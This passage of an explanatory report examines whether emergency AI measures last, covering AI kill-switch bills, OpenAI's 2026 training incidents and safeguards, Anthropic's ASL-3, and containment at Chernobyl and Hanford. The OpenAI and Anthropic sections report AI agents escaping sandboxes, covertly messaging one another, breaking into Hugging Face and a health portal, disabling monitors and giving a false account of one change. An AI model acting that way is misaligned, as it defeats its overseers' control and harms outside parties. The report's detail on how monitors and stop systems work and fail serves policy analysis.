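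The controls have nevertheless survived a change of president and are still growing. A further rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires licenses for certain shipments to overseas data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Kasanmascheff, in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Lawmakers from both parties want to add restrictions to the annual defense bill, so part of a system that began with two letters may soon be written into law. In January 2026, a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would give Congress 30 days to block certain chip licenses.

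The government quickly abandoned one part of the system. A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, Commerce issued the AI diffusion rule, also as an interim final rule. It sorted countries into three groups and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models (those whose weights are unpublished). Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from May 15, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it and told officials not to enforce it. The text remained in the federal regulations for months afterwards, so anyone who read them without knowing about the announcement would have thought the rule still applied.

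The diffusion rule and the China controls had the same legal form and came from the same agency, so legal form cannot explain why only the China controls lasted. Politics explains part of the difference. Both parties support keeping the best chips from China, while the diffusion rule angered friendly countries and American chipmakers. Timing probably mattered too. By 2025 companies had built export departments and designed entire products around the China controls, but hardly any had reorganized around the diffusion rule because its main requirements had not yet taken effect.

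### Are executive orders easy to revoke and statutes hard to move?

People often contrast executive action, which is fast and easy to revoke, with statutes, which are slow to pass but durable. The Atlantic Council does this in calling for an act of Congress.

The claim that emergency orders are faster than legislation holds up well. The Fable order came three days after the model's release, and the Garante's orders took effect immediately. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from the European Commission's proposal in April 2021 to entry into force in August 2024. In the US Congress, none of the main AI safety bills introduced after the summer of 2026 has yet become law.

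Executive action can be revoked, but that is a poor guide to how long a measure will last. Commerce withdrew the Fable order in eighteen days and abandoned the diffusion rule in four months, yet its China chip controls are more than four years old. The agencies that wrote China's Interim Measures could also revoke them, but have not. The orders against OpenAI and Anthropic ended after each company took steps that the regulator accepted. But no chipmaker can resolve the concern behind the China controls, which is about what the Chinese government and military might do with the chips. These are only a few cases, and the diffusion rule shows that an order can also end because a new government dislikes it.

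Statutes have been less dependable than the contrast with emergency orders suggests. The EU's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help decide who gets a loan. Most of these duties were to apply on August 2, 2026, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices a year later. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the two dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, The National Law Review reported that month.

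European legislators spent more than three years passing the AI Act and about eight months postponing part of it. The postponed duties remain law, and supporters of the delay can fairly argue that enforcing them without standards would have caused confusion and done little for safety. But no company has yet had to comply with the high-risk rules, and an order in force in 2026 would have protected job applicants sooner. Like the diffusion rule, the Act gave companies time to prepare, and opponents used that time to argue for changing the rule before anyone depended on it.

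A statute does make it harder for an executive body to reverse course on its own. Commerce could stop enforcing the diffusion rule with an announcement, but the Commission needed the European Parliament and the member states to agree before it could move the AI Act's dates. This is a reason to prefer a statute for protection against a lasting danger, provided that its duties begin soon and do not depend on documents that nobody has written yet. The argument is weaker for a statute that only authorizes emergency orders, because the power is durable but each order may still last three weeks or many years.

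### The emergency powers now proposed

California and members of Congress have proposed statutes of that kind. Governor Newsom commissioned a review in September 2026 through the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after incidents in which AI agents defeated security measures. The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, dated November 16, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development, and take the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

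Officials could use the shutdown power if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes it as a power for when a company refuses to contain its own system. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it while the case is heard. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate in advance that they can shut their models down, which is useful because an untested shutdown might fail.

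Under the proposal, officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and rescind an order once the imminent danger has passed, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate each order, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance.

The duty to rescind sets a condition for ending an order, which would be an improvement on the Fable order, which had no stated test for lifting it. People could still disagree about when that condition is met. After a jailbreak like Amazon's, for example, the state might consider the danger over when the company blocks that technique, or only when independent testers fail to find another. Fear of blame would push officials toward the second test. The review after each order could reduce this problem over time by building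 a record of earlier decisions, which the private settlement over Fable 5 did not do.

None of this is binding yet. California's legislators return on December 7, 2026, and would have to pass a law before the state could use such a power. Xavier Becerra, who won the election to succeed Newsom, has said he will move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law". Some version is therefore fairly likely to pass, though the conditions for lifting an order could easily change as legislators negotiate.

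The main federal proposal is H.R. 9917, the *AI Kill Switch Act*, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on July 23, 2026. It would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, and to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model, cut off its users or shut it down entirely.

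The department could order any of those steps after a "covered incident". These include unintended behavior that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and a model's concealment of its actions from a monitor. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users and confirm that it had complied, which the department would then verify by audit or inspection. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

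Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order. The order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would automatically fail if the department did not answer within five days. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days. The department would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for doing so.

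The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting one. An order must be proportionate to the incident, so a company could challenge it in court on that ground, but if the court upheld the order, the department could leave it in place indefinitely. This gap is surprising because the bill specifies in detail what happens in the first five days. California's proposal is better on this point, and so is the Atlantic Council's suggestion that emergency orders expire after thirty days unless officials renew them with new evidence.

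The bill might not have covered the events that made emergency powers a political issue. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing, and Amazon's researchers seem to have been testing Fable 5 when they found their technique. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) suggests the exclusion might also apply to the break-in at Hugging Face in July, which began inside an OpenAI test. Even if the bill passed, Commerce could keep using export controls in such cases, because the bill doesn't limit that older power.

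In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year, and he has been elected chair of the House Democrats, which gives him more influence over the agenda from January. Other proposals have moved no further. In September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote on a separate bill that would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it (News, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The Frontier Act, a broader House bill, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026).

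The Frontier Act also matters to California because, as introduced, it would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers in several areas, including audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors published an outline that would instead let states keep stricter laws, but she has not yet released the text of a revised bill.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, and Trump has resisted measures that he thinks would slow the industry. A federal shutdown law would therefore need either his signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto. If the Kill Switch Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, its sponsors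 will have to reintroduce it.

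## What has become of the safeguards AI companies adopted after incidents?

No American law yet explicitly lets officials shut down an AI model in an emergency, so developers chose most of the safeguards on unreleased models themselves. OpenAI's are the easiest to follow over time because the company published dated reports on a series of failures in 2026. In a little over four months, it made a repair that failed within days, paused training twice, and built a system for stopping experiments, which it had lacked at the start. Most of this account comes from OpenAI itself, although outside investigators examined part of the evidence.

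### A repair that held for three days

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. In many of the training tasks, the agents were supposed to have no internet access and no way to contact one another, but some found ways to do both through a shared internal service, where they left one another messages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first message to May 12 and the first unintended internet access to May 26. On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test broke into the same service. The test measured how well models could find and exploit software flaws, and OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its commercial products to see the models' full ability.

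An internal team had noticed some of the messages and internet access in late May. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to the cybersecurity test, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it, according to OpenAI's August technical report. On July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Over the next two days, the security team took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. Testing resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had internet access again, through a previously unknown flaw.

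The responders had treated the problem as a break-in at one service. They closed the route they knew of, but the agents were still trying to get out and soon found new ways to exchange messages. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not yet understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. They therefore restarted the same kind of test three days after the crash, with no way to detect a second attempt quickly.

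Between July 11 and July 13, agents looking for answers to the test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network on July 19, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and announced its involvement on July 21.

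### The measures of August

OpenAI first halted research in which its most capable models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what else could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety.

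The July break-in was only one reason for OpenAI's new safeguards, which the company told reporters were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On August 7, OpenAI had concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have "Critical" cybersecurity capabilities. The company's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks, uses that term for a model that can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the policy required OpenAI to slow work on such a model until it had suitable safeguards.

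That second reason may help the measures last. Memories of an incident fade, and managers can argue that engineers have fixed whatever caused it, but a rule that depends on what a model can do will apply to more models as they improve, unless the company changes the rule.

The new isolation rules required separate layers of protection, so that an agent that broke through one layer would still not reach the internet. Monitoring changed more. OpenAI already had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but it had not run them on the tests behind the July attack. It now required monitoring whenever a model could use tools during reinforcement learning or evaluation and was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The company aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious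 alerts, staff were to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

OpenAI estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors. It later replayed the records of the July attack through the expanded system. The system raised an alarm at the point in the records about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That is encouraging, but a replay is an easier test than a new attack, because OpenAI had by then studied the July records closely and used them to improve its monitors' ability to spot that kind of behavior.

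OpenAI also changed how it trains models, and now rewards them for reporting that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. Agents that could not succeed legitimately had kept going and tried riskier methods. The July test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages came from that unsolved group.

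OpenAI searched its records for incidents it had missed. On August 11, it discovered that an agent had gained unauthorized access to an Australian health-services portal on June 18. It told the Australian government on September 10. A week later, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) described further incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

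### September: a quick alert and a slow stop

On September 20, an agent in a training run got through a gap in the network restrictions and asked a public chatbot questions, apparently only to get help with a search task. OpenAI considered this "a lot less severe" than some of its earlier incidents, but it was the first escape since the August hardening and therefore the first real test of the new measures.

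Detection worked fairly well, but the automatic stop failed. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times from OpenAI's report. The agent received its first outside reply at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert at 10:02, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and the staff became unsure whether it was supposed to stop at all. Someone stopped it by hand at 12:34.

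Under the August rule, staff should have paused the run by about 10:35 unless they could show that the alarm was false, but they paused it about two hours late. The rule had assigned the decision to people, but an automatic stop that only partly worked had made it unclear who was responsible for that decision. On the day OpenAI published its report, the head of New York's City Council proposed requiring an off switch in every AI system sold in the city. Infobae replied that OpenAI already had a switch and had been slow to decide to use it.

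The failure also undermined the run's safety case. OpenAI had argued that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring detected this agent, but Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI then found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and that monitoring had underrated the severity of some of those cases. In some of them, an agent's failure to obtain the information it was looking for had counted as evidence that it never got out.

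After an AI agent bypassed its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, it also added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the escape, and decided never to resume training the model involved.

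OpenAI restarted training on October 1, eleven days after the escape. By then, its own red-teaming agents had found ways to leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* adds that they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. OpenAI repaired these and concluded that there was no remaining route that agents "could trivially exploit while concealing their activity", as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. This standard is modest, since it allows routes that are difficult to use or easy to detect, but it may also be the most anyone could honestly promise after such results. OpenAI itself set the conditions and decided when it had met them.

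Within a week, agents had twice disabled part of the monitoring. On October 3, an agent doing routine work switched off a monitor's alerts after misunderstanding an instruction. On October 6, another removed monitoring from some software it was moving, then gave a false account of the change. Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) reports that OpenAI caught each case on the day it happened and did not conclude that the agents were trying to escape oversight. Neither case reached the top severity level, so the automatic stop did not apply. OpenAI also acknowledged several earlier cases in which work had begun with monitoring disabled.

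These incidents resemble configuration drift, except that AI agents made the changes, and they can make many more changes in a day than human administrators do. OpenAI strengthened the automatic reviewer that checks its coding agents' actions so that it can block attempts to disable monitoring. The company was also working on a way to end any job that lacks required monitoring, which would make the monitoring requirement fail-closed.

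### How Control Room works

OpenAI announced a system called Control Room on November 9. It addresses the step that went wrong in September, between deciding to stop a job and stopping it.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that OpenAI requires an approved safety case for every research job that uses AI agents. When a researcher starts a job, such as a training run or an evaluation, the job's software requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, which checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system instructs Control Room to mark the identifier as terminated, and the engines then refuse the job's requests. The rest of the job's software may keep running, but it can't get any more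 output from the model.

A job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order. Because the engines handle so many requests, the system briefly stores recent permissions instead of looking each one up every time. An engine may act on a stored permission until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to eliminate the delay.

Control Room is also fail-closed, meaning that the engines refuse every request if it breaks down. It works through the engines that run the models. There are relatively few of these, while OpenAI's research teams run many different programs and change them often. An agent that edits one project's code, as in the October 6 incident, should therefore have a much harder time removing the stop mechanism than removing a monitor built into that project.

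Most of the two and a half hours in September passed before anyone decided to stop the run, while the 35 seconds begin only after that decision, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Control Room could still shorten the time before the decision, because a monitoring system can send the stop order itself in serious cases, but it doesn't help with an escape that the monitors miss. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test of the system, and no figures on how often it has stopped a job or how many of those stops were false alarms.

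Because the design is fail-closed, researchers with deadlines will want a way around Control Room if it often breaks down. OpenAI seems to have expected something like this, since it continuously checks for unauthorized engines that skip the permission step.

### What ended, what stayed and what OpenAI replaced

Most of the measures that stopped work outright have ended. OpenAI eased the July halt one workload at a time, ended the August pause after two weeks and lifted the September pause on October 1. It is less clear when the hold on the largest run ended, because the October restart covered the company's most capable models in general. An earlier case in 2026 was similar. IT Brief New Zealand reports that after a model worked around its restrictions, OpenAI withdrew it from internal use, rebuilt parts of the monitoring, and then restored it with limited access. It is not surprising that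 the pauses were short, since a pause has a continuing cost that everyone in the company can see.

Several other measures have **become standing practice**. The broader monitoring continued after both restarts and has expanded. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, says it now covers every internal use in which one of the company's most capable models has tools. On September 29, OpenAI described safety cases as an "aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Six weeks later, a research job that used agents needed an approved safety case. These documents may still be less rigorous than those for aircraft or nuclear plants, a standard that OpenAI itself says is hard to meet.

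The ban on live internet access during training of the most capable models also remains in place for now. OpenAI plans to keep it until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company did not say what those improvements would be. This makes the condition for lifting the ban only nominal, since outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met it. The ban may still last because OpenAI gives its agents a stored copy of part of the web to train on, so the ban disrupts its work less than a pause would.

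OpenAI replaced other measures with stronger ones. After the July repair, it redesigned the whole research network, and it introduced Control Room in place of the unreliable automatic stop. In August, monitoring began with quick detectors that examined a model's internal activity and passed on anything suspicious. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that by October 29, the most important training runs and internal coding work were going straight to review by another AI model. Someone who checked in November only for the August detectors might have concluded that OpenAI had cut back its monitoring of those training runs, when they were getting a more thorough check.

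All of these measures are less than five months old, and new incidents kept occurring through October. OpenAI has therefore not yet had to justify their cost during a long period without incidents, when managers would be more tempted to reduce them.

### Anthropic's provisional protections

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic activated AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections for its new model Claude Opus 4, calling the step precautionary and provisional. ASL-3 is one of the levels in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which matches safeguards to what its models can do. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, but unlike with earlier models, it could not rule this out.

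The protections included classifiers that block requests for help with such weapons, and more than a hundred security controls to make the model's weights harder to steal. Anthropic said that it might loosen or remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 had not reached the danger level. Instead, it released its next top models, including Claude Opus 4.5 that November, under the same standard. Each new model was more capable than the last, which made it harder to show that the protections were unnecessary, so the condition for loosening them was unlikely to be met.

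The classifiers also became cheaper to run. The first version that Anthropic described publicly, in early 2025, added about 24 percent to the computing cost of running a model, while a version from January 2026 added about 1 percent. Anthropic also got the classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. These improvements probably did a good deal to keep the classifiers in place. The drop in cost suggests that OpenAI's 20 percent monitoring cost could fall too, although watching an agent's behavior over many hours may well be harder than screening conversations for dangerous chemistry.

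Anthropic weakened or dropped other parts of the policy. About a week before it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard so that the company no longer had to protect the weights against some employees who already had access to the systems that handle them. The policy had also committed Anthropic to pausing training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to make them safe. Anthropic dropped that commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing partly that pausing alone would achieve little if its competitors carried on. The ASL-3 protections, which it had called provisional, remained in place after that.

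After OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had also broken into real systems during evaluations, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports. Anthropic's September assessment covers four such incidents. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic did not blame the mistake alone, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

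Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on August 19 that Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might call for a pause. But Anthropic was still disclosing incidents three weeks later. The clearest sign of change since then is in how its models behave. In one of Anthropic's tests, which uses a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios. Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, did so in 3.1 percent.

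If that improvement carries over to real work, it is valuable, because the other safeguards are needed less often when a model does not try to leave its sandbox. However, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behavior outside tests harder to predict. Anthropic also has to produce and test good behavior again in each successor, whereas a network block stays in place when the model changes.

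### What keeps a company's measures in place

A written commitment made before the emergency had the clearest effect in 2026. In August, before Astra had caused any known harm, OpenAI slowed work on the model because a policy it had already published required it to. But the company's leaders keep considerable discretion. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, and the leadership may reject its recommendations, with a board committee overseeing the decision. The policy also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable protections, provided it says so publicly.

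OpenAI can also rewrite the policy, and in August it said it would do so to add the new safeguards. The next version may well be stricter, but Anthropic's changes show that a rewrite can also make a policy less strict.

California law now somewhat limits companies' freedom to weaken their safeguards. Since January 2026, large developers have had to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. They can still adopt a weaker rule if they publish the change and their reasons. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. The document describes the Preparedness Framework as including internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Those practices, which may include measures such as Control Room, are easier to drop than the ones the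 law covers.

Lawsuits add another kind of pressure. California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the July attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Dropping its monitoring during the case would be awkward for OpenAI, which has said that this monitoring would have caught the attackers more than a day before they reached Hugging Face. The suit could also make companies more cautious about publishing detailed reports that help plaintiffs, which would leave outsiders with less to check.

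Outside reviewers have found problems that the companies had missed or not disclosed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research reported in October that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. They studied the monitoring as it stood in July, so the report does not show how many gaps remained after the autumn repairs. METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misbehavior was low as of July. It tentatively agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of the safeguards. That reason will weaken with each new model. These reviews also require the companies' permission, so a company that wanted to relax its safeguards quietly could stop inviting reviewers.

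Cost and competition constantly push companies to weaken their safeguards, while lawsuits and reviews push the other way only occasionally. OpenAI says its new security standards have caused large costs and delays, and those delays give competitors time to catch up. Although the leading companies have all endorsed "pacing" their development, Axios observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Control Room is probably more likely to survive than the monitoring it depends on, because it should cost little to run and a breakdown would be obvious. The monitoring uses computing power that researchers would like for training. OpenAI could save much of that power by raising the capability level at which monitoring is required or by checking a smaller share of each model's activity, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice unless OpenAI told them.

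## How long does physical containment built in a hurry last?

Physical barriers deteriorate with age, although nobody can weaken a concrete wall by changing a setting, as OpenAI could with its monitoring. Whatever lies behind a barrier can also make repairs harder than the original construction. The Chernobyl shelter of 1986, the floodgates that protected New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, and the oldest waste tanks at Hanford, a former plutonium factory in Washington State, all served longer than engineers expected. Like the famous emergency laws, they are a biased sample, but they show how such structures age.

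### The Chernobyl shelter

An explosion destroyed Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power plant, in Soviet Ukraine, on April 26, 1986. Crews covered the ruin with the Shelter Object, often called the sarcophagus. Construction took 206 days, according to the plant's own account, Chornobyl NPP's *Project to transform the Shelter Object into an environmentally safe system* (Chornobyl is the Ukrainian spelling). Gramotkin, Nemchynov and Nosenko (2011), in *The Chernobyl Disaster in Ukraine*, put the materials at 250,000 cubic meters of concrete and 7,000 metric tons of steel. The structure enclosed more than 95 percent of the highly radioactive fuel.

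Radiation kept crews from clearing the ruins or working beside them for long, so they rested the new roof on what was left of the reactor building, which the explosion had damaged. The west wall, which carried one end of the main roof beams, leaned outward by 64 to 85 centimeters. Workers set large prefabricated pieces in place from a distance, and many of these rest on their supports without welds or bolts. Concrete also ran into rooms it wasn't meant to fill. According to ISP NPP (2025), a Ukrainian institute for nuclear safety, this made the rooms much harder to reach and greatly increased the amount of radioactive waste.

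In December 1988, Soviet scientists estimated that the shelter would need major restoration in 20 to 30 years. In later surveys, engineers found the structures so badly deformed that they could not estimate the remaining life by the methods in the building code. In 1995, a consortium called Alliance concluded that the shelter was unstable and would not withstand an earthquake. It recommended strengthening the shelter and building a new enclosure, and considered any delay unacceptable. The G7 countries backed a plan in 1997, but the main strengthening work did not begin until 2004.

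Every repair exposed workers to radiation, so engineers looked for the smallest number that would be enough. The 1997 plan listed 29. Gramotkin and colleagues recount that engineers cut the list to 15 by assuming the strengthened parts had to last only 10 to 15 years, until a new enclosure stood over them. They then cut it to nine after reconsidering how strong a tornado the roof had to survive. The hardest job was building a steel tower about 49 meters high beside the west wall. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Project to transform the Shelter Object*, the tower took on 80 percent of the load from the roof beams and the light roof, and crews finished it in May 2008.

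The engineers had calculated a 13 percent probability that the supports of the largest beam would fail under a sideways load, and expected the repairs to reduce this to 0.1 percent. When they recalculated after the work, the western zone easily met their target of 0.1 percent or less, but the northern and southern zones missed it, at 0.2 to 1 percent. That was still a large improvement, and the plant counted on the structure lasting another 15 years, until 2023.

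The replacement, a steel arch called the New Safe Confinement, is designed to last 100 years. Its builders assembled it a short distance away, where radiation was lower, and slid it over the old shelter in November 2016. It went into full service in 2019. The arch cost €1.5 billion, with money from 45 donor countries, according to Chornobyl NPP (2025). With the rest of the shelter program, the total was about €2.1 billion.

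The old shelter is still inside the arch. Cranes under the arch's roof were supposed to dismantle its unstable parts by October 2023, when the 15 years ran out. The plant missed that date and blamed unreliable funding and COVID-19, among other things, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. The regulator then moved both the dismantling deadline and the end of the shelter's service life to October 31, 2029. The extension covers structures "whose collapse probability is very high", according to Chornobyl NPP's *Service life of Shelter facility unstable building structures extended for 6 years*. Part of the 1986 work had already collapsed in February 2013, when about 600 square meters of roof and wall by the turbine hall gave way under snow, without any measured rise in radiation.

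### The drone strike on the replacement

On February 14, 2025, a Russian drone hit the arch, though Russia denied responsibility. It tore a 15-square-meter hole through the inner and outer cladding and damaged about 200 square meters of panels, according to *Making Chornobyl safe* from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), which manages the donors' money. Fires then smoldered inside the roof for more than two weeks. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, had a team at the site. Its *Update 280* (March 2025) reported that the strike had compromised the arch's ability to confine radioactive material, but that radiation at the site had not risen.

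The fire did more lasting harm than the hole. The cladding has an inner and an outer skin with a sealed gap between them, where a ventilation system kept the air dry and at slightly raised pressure. This protected the steel from rust and helped keep contamination in. The fire spread through the layers over a large area and burned the membranes that joined the two halves of the arch and sealed it to its foundations. Damp outside air now gets in, and the system can no longer keep the steel dry, EBRD officials told Kyiv Post.

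Plant staff and emergency crews temporarily closed the hole in October 2025 to get through the winter. An IAEA mission that November confirmed that the arch had lost some of its design functions, including confinement, though its load-bearing frame and monitoring systems were intact. By April 2026, the plant considered the 1986 shelter to be working as its operating rules required, but the arch to be doing so only in part (Chornobyl NPP, 2026). The stopgap was therefore meeting its requirements more fully than its replacement, though those requirements were much less demanding.

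In late 2026, the arch still had only temporary repairs. Donors meeting in Paris on November 9 pledged €303 million, but Ukraine's energy minister says €500 million or more is needed. Under the EBRD's timetable, reported in Interfax-Ukraine's *Paris donor conference raises EUR 303 mln to restore Chornobyl NSC* (2026), a much better cost estimate is due by the end of 2027, and the main works are due to run from early 2028 to the end of 2030.

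The plant's director general expects to start dismantling the old shelter only after the arch is repaired, according to Chornobyl NPP's *On the eve of the Assembly of the International Chornobyl Cooperation Account* (2026). Even if the repairs finish on schedule, the shelter's approved service life will have ended fourteen months earlier. The plant will almost certainly have to ask for another extension, which the rules allow if it can justify one on safety grounds. When the repairs finish, the shelter, which crews built in 206 days, will have been standing for well over forty years.

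### The floodgates and pumps of New Orleans

Three large canals carry rainwater from New Orleans north to Lake Pontchartrain. On August 29, 2005, Hurricane Katrina pushed lake water up the canals, and floodwalls on two of them gave way. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the walls, could not rebuild all of them before the next hurricane season began on June 1, 2006. It decided instead to put steel gates near the canal mouths and close them when a storm approached.

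When closed, the gates keep the lake out but also trap the rainwater that the city pumps into the canals. The Corps had only a few months to get more pumps to lift that water past the gates. It ordered 34, later 40, for about $27 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2007 that the Corps had installed the pumps knowing they were defective. Corps officials had reasoned that some pumping capacity was better than none. Crews removed and repaired the pumps after the 2006 hurricane season, during which no hurricane hit the city.

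That choice was defensible, but it left New Orleans with much less protection in the summer of 2006 than a visitor seeing the new gates would have assumed. The gates and pumps worked when operators used them during Hurricane Gustav in 2008 and Hurricane Isaac in 2012, and the canals did not flood the city either time.

The Corps had expected the interim works to last about five to seven years, but they served for nearly twelve, partly because of a dispute over the contract for the permanent stations. The Corps awarded the contract in 2011, but a losing bidder protested and the GAO upheld the protest. The Corps made a second award, for about $615 million, in 2013, and the permanent gates and pumps were ready for the 2018 hurricane season. Brackish water corroded the interim pumps, and the Corps had to lift some out for repair. Contractors have since removed the interim structures. The new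 stations have also aged faster than planned, and inspectors found corrosion in their pumps within a few years.

### The single-shell tanks at Hanford

The United States built Hanford during the Second World War to make plutonium for atomic bombs. This left large amounts of highly radioactive liquid, and nobody had a permanent way to dispose of it. Crews built the first 64 underground storage tanks in 1943 and 1944, and by 1964 there were 149, the largest holding a million gallons. Each has a single steel liner inside a concrete shell. Engineers expected a tank to last roughly 20 to 25 years, but the oldest have now held waste for about 80.

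To economize, the builders lined the tanks with ordinary carbon steel. The acidic waste would have corroded through it, so operators added lye to neutralize the acid. This protected the steel but made the later cleanup harder, because it increased the volume of waste and made much of the radioactive material settle into thick sludge, which is much harder to pump out than liquid.

Operators suspected a leak as early as 1956. The Department of Energy, which owns the site, now assumes that 67 of the tanks have leaked, and estimates that they have lost about a million gallons in total. Operators stopped adding waste to the single-shell tanks in 1980. By the mid-2000s, they had pumped most of the free-draining liquid into 28 newer tanks with two steel shells. Although this did nothing for the old tanks themselves, it was probably the most useful repair anyone made, because it left less liquid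 to leak.

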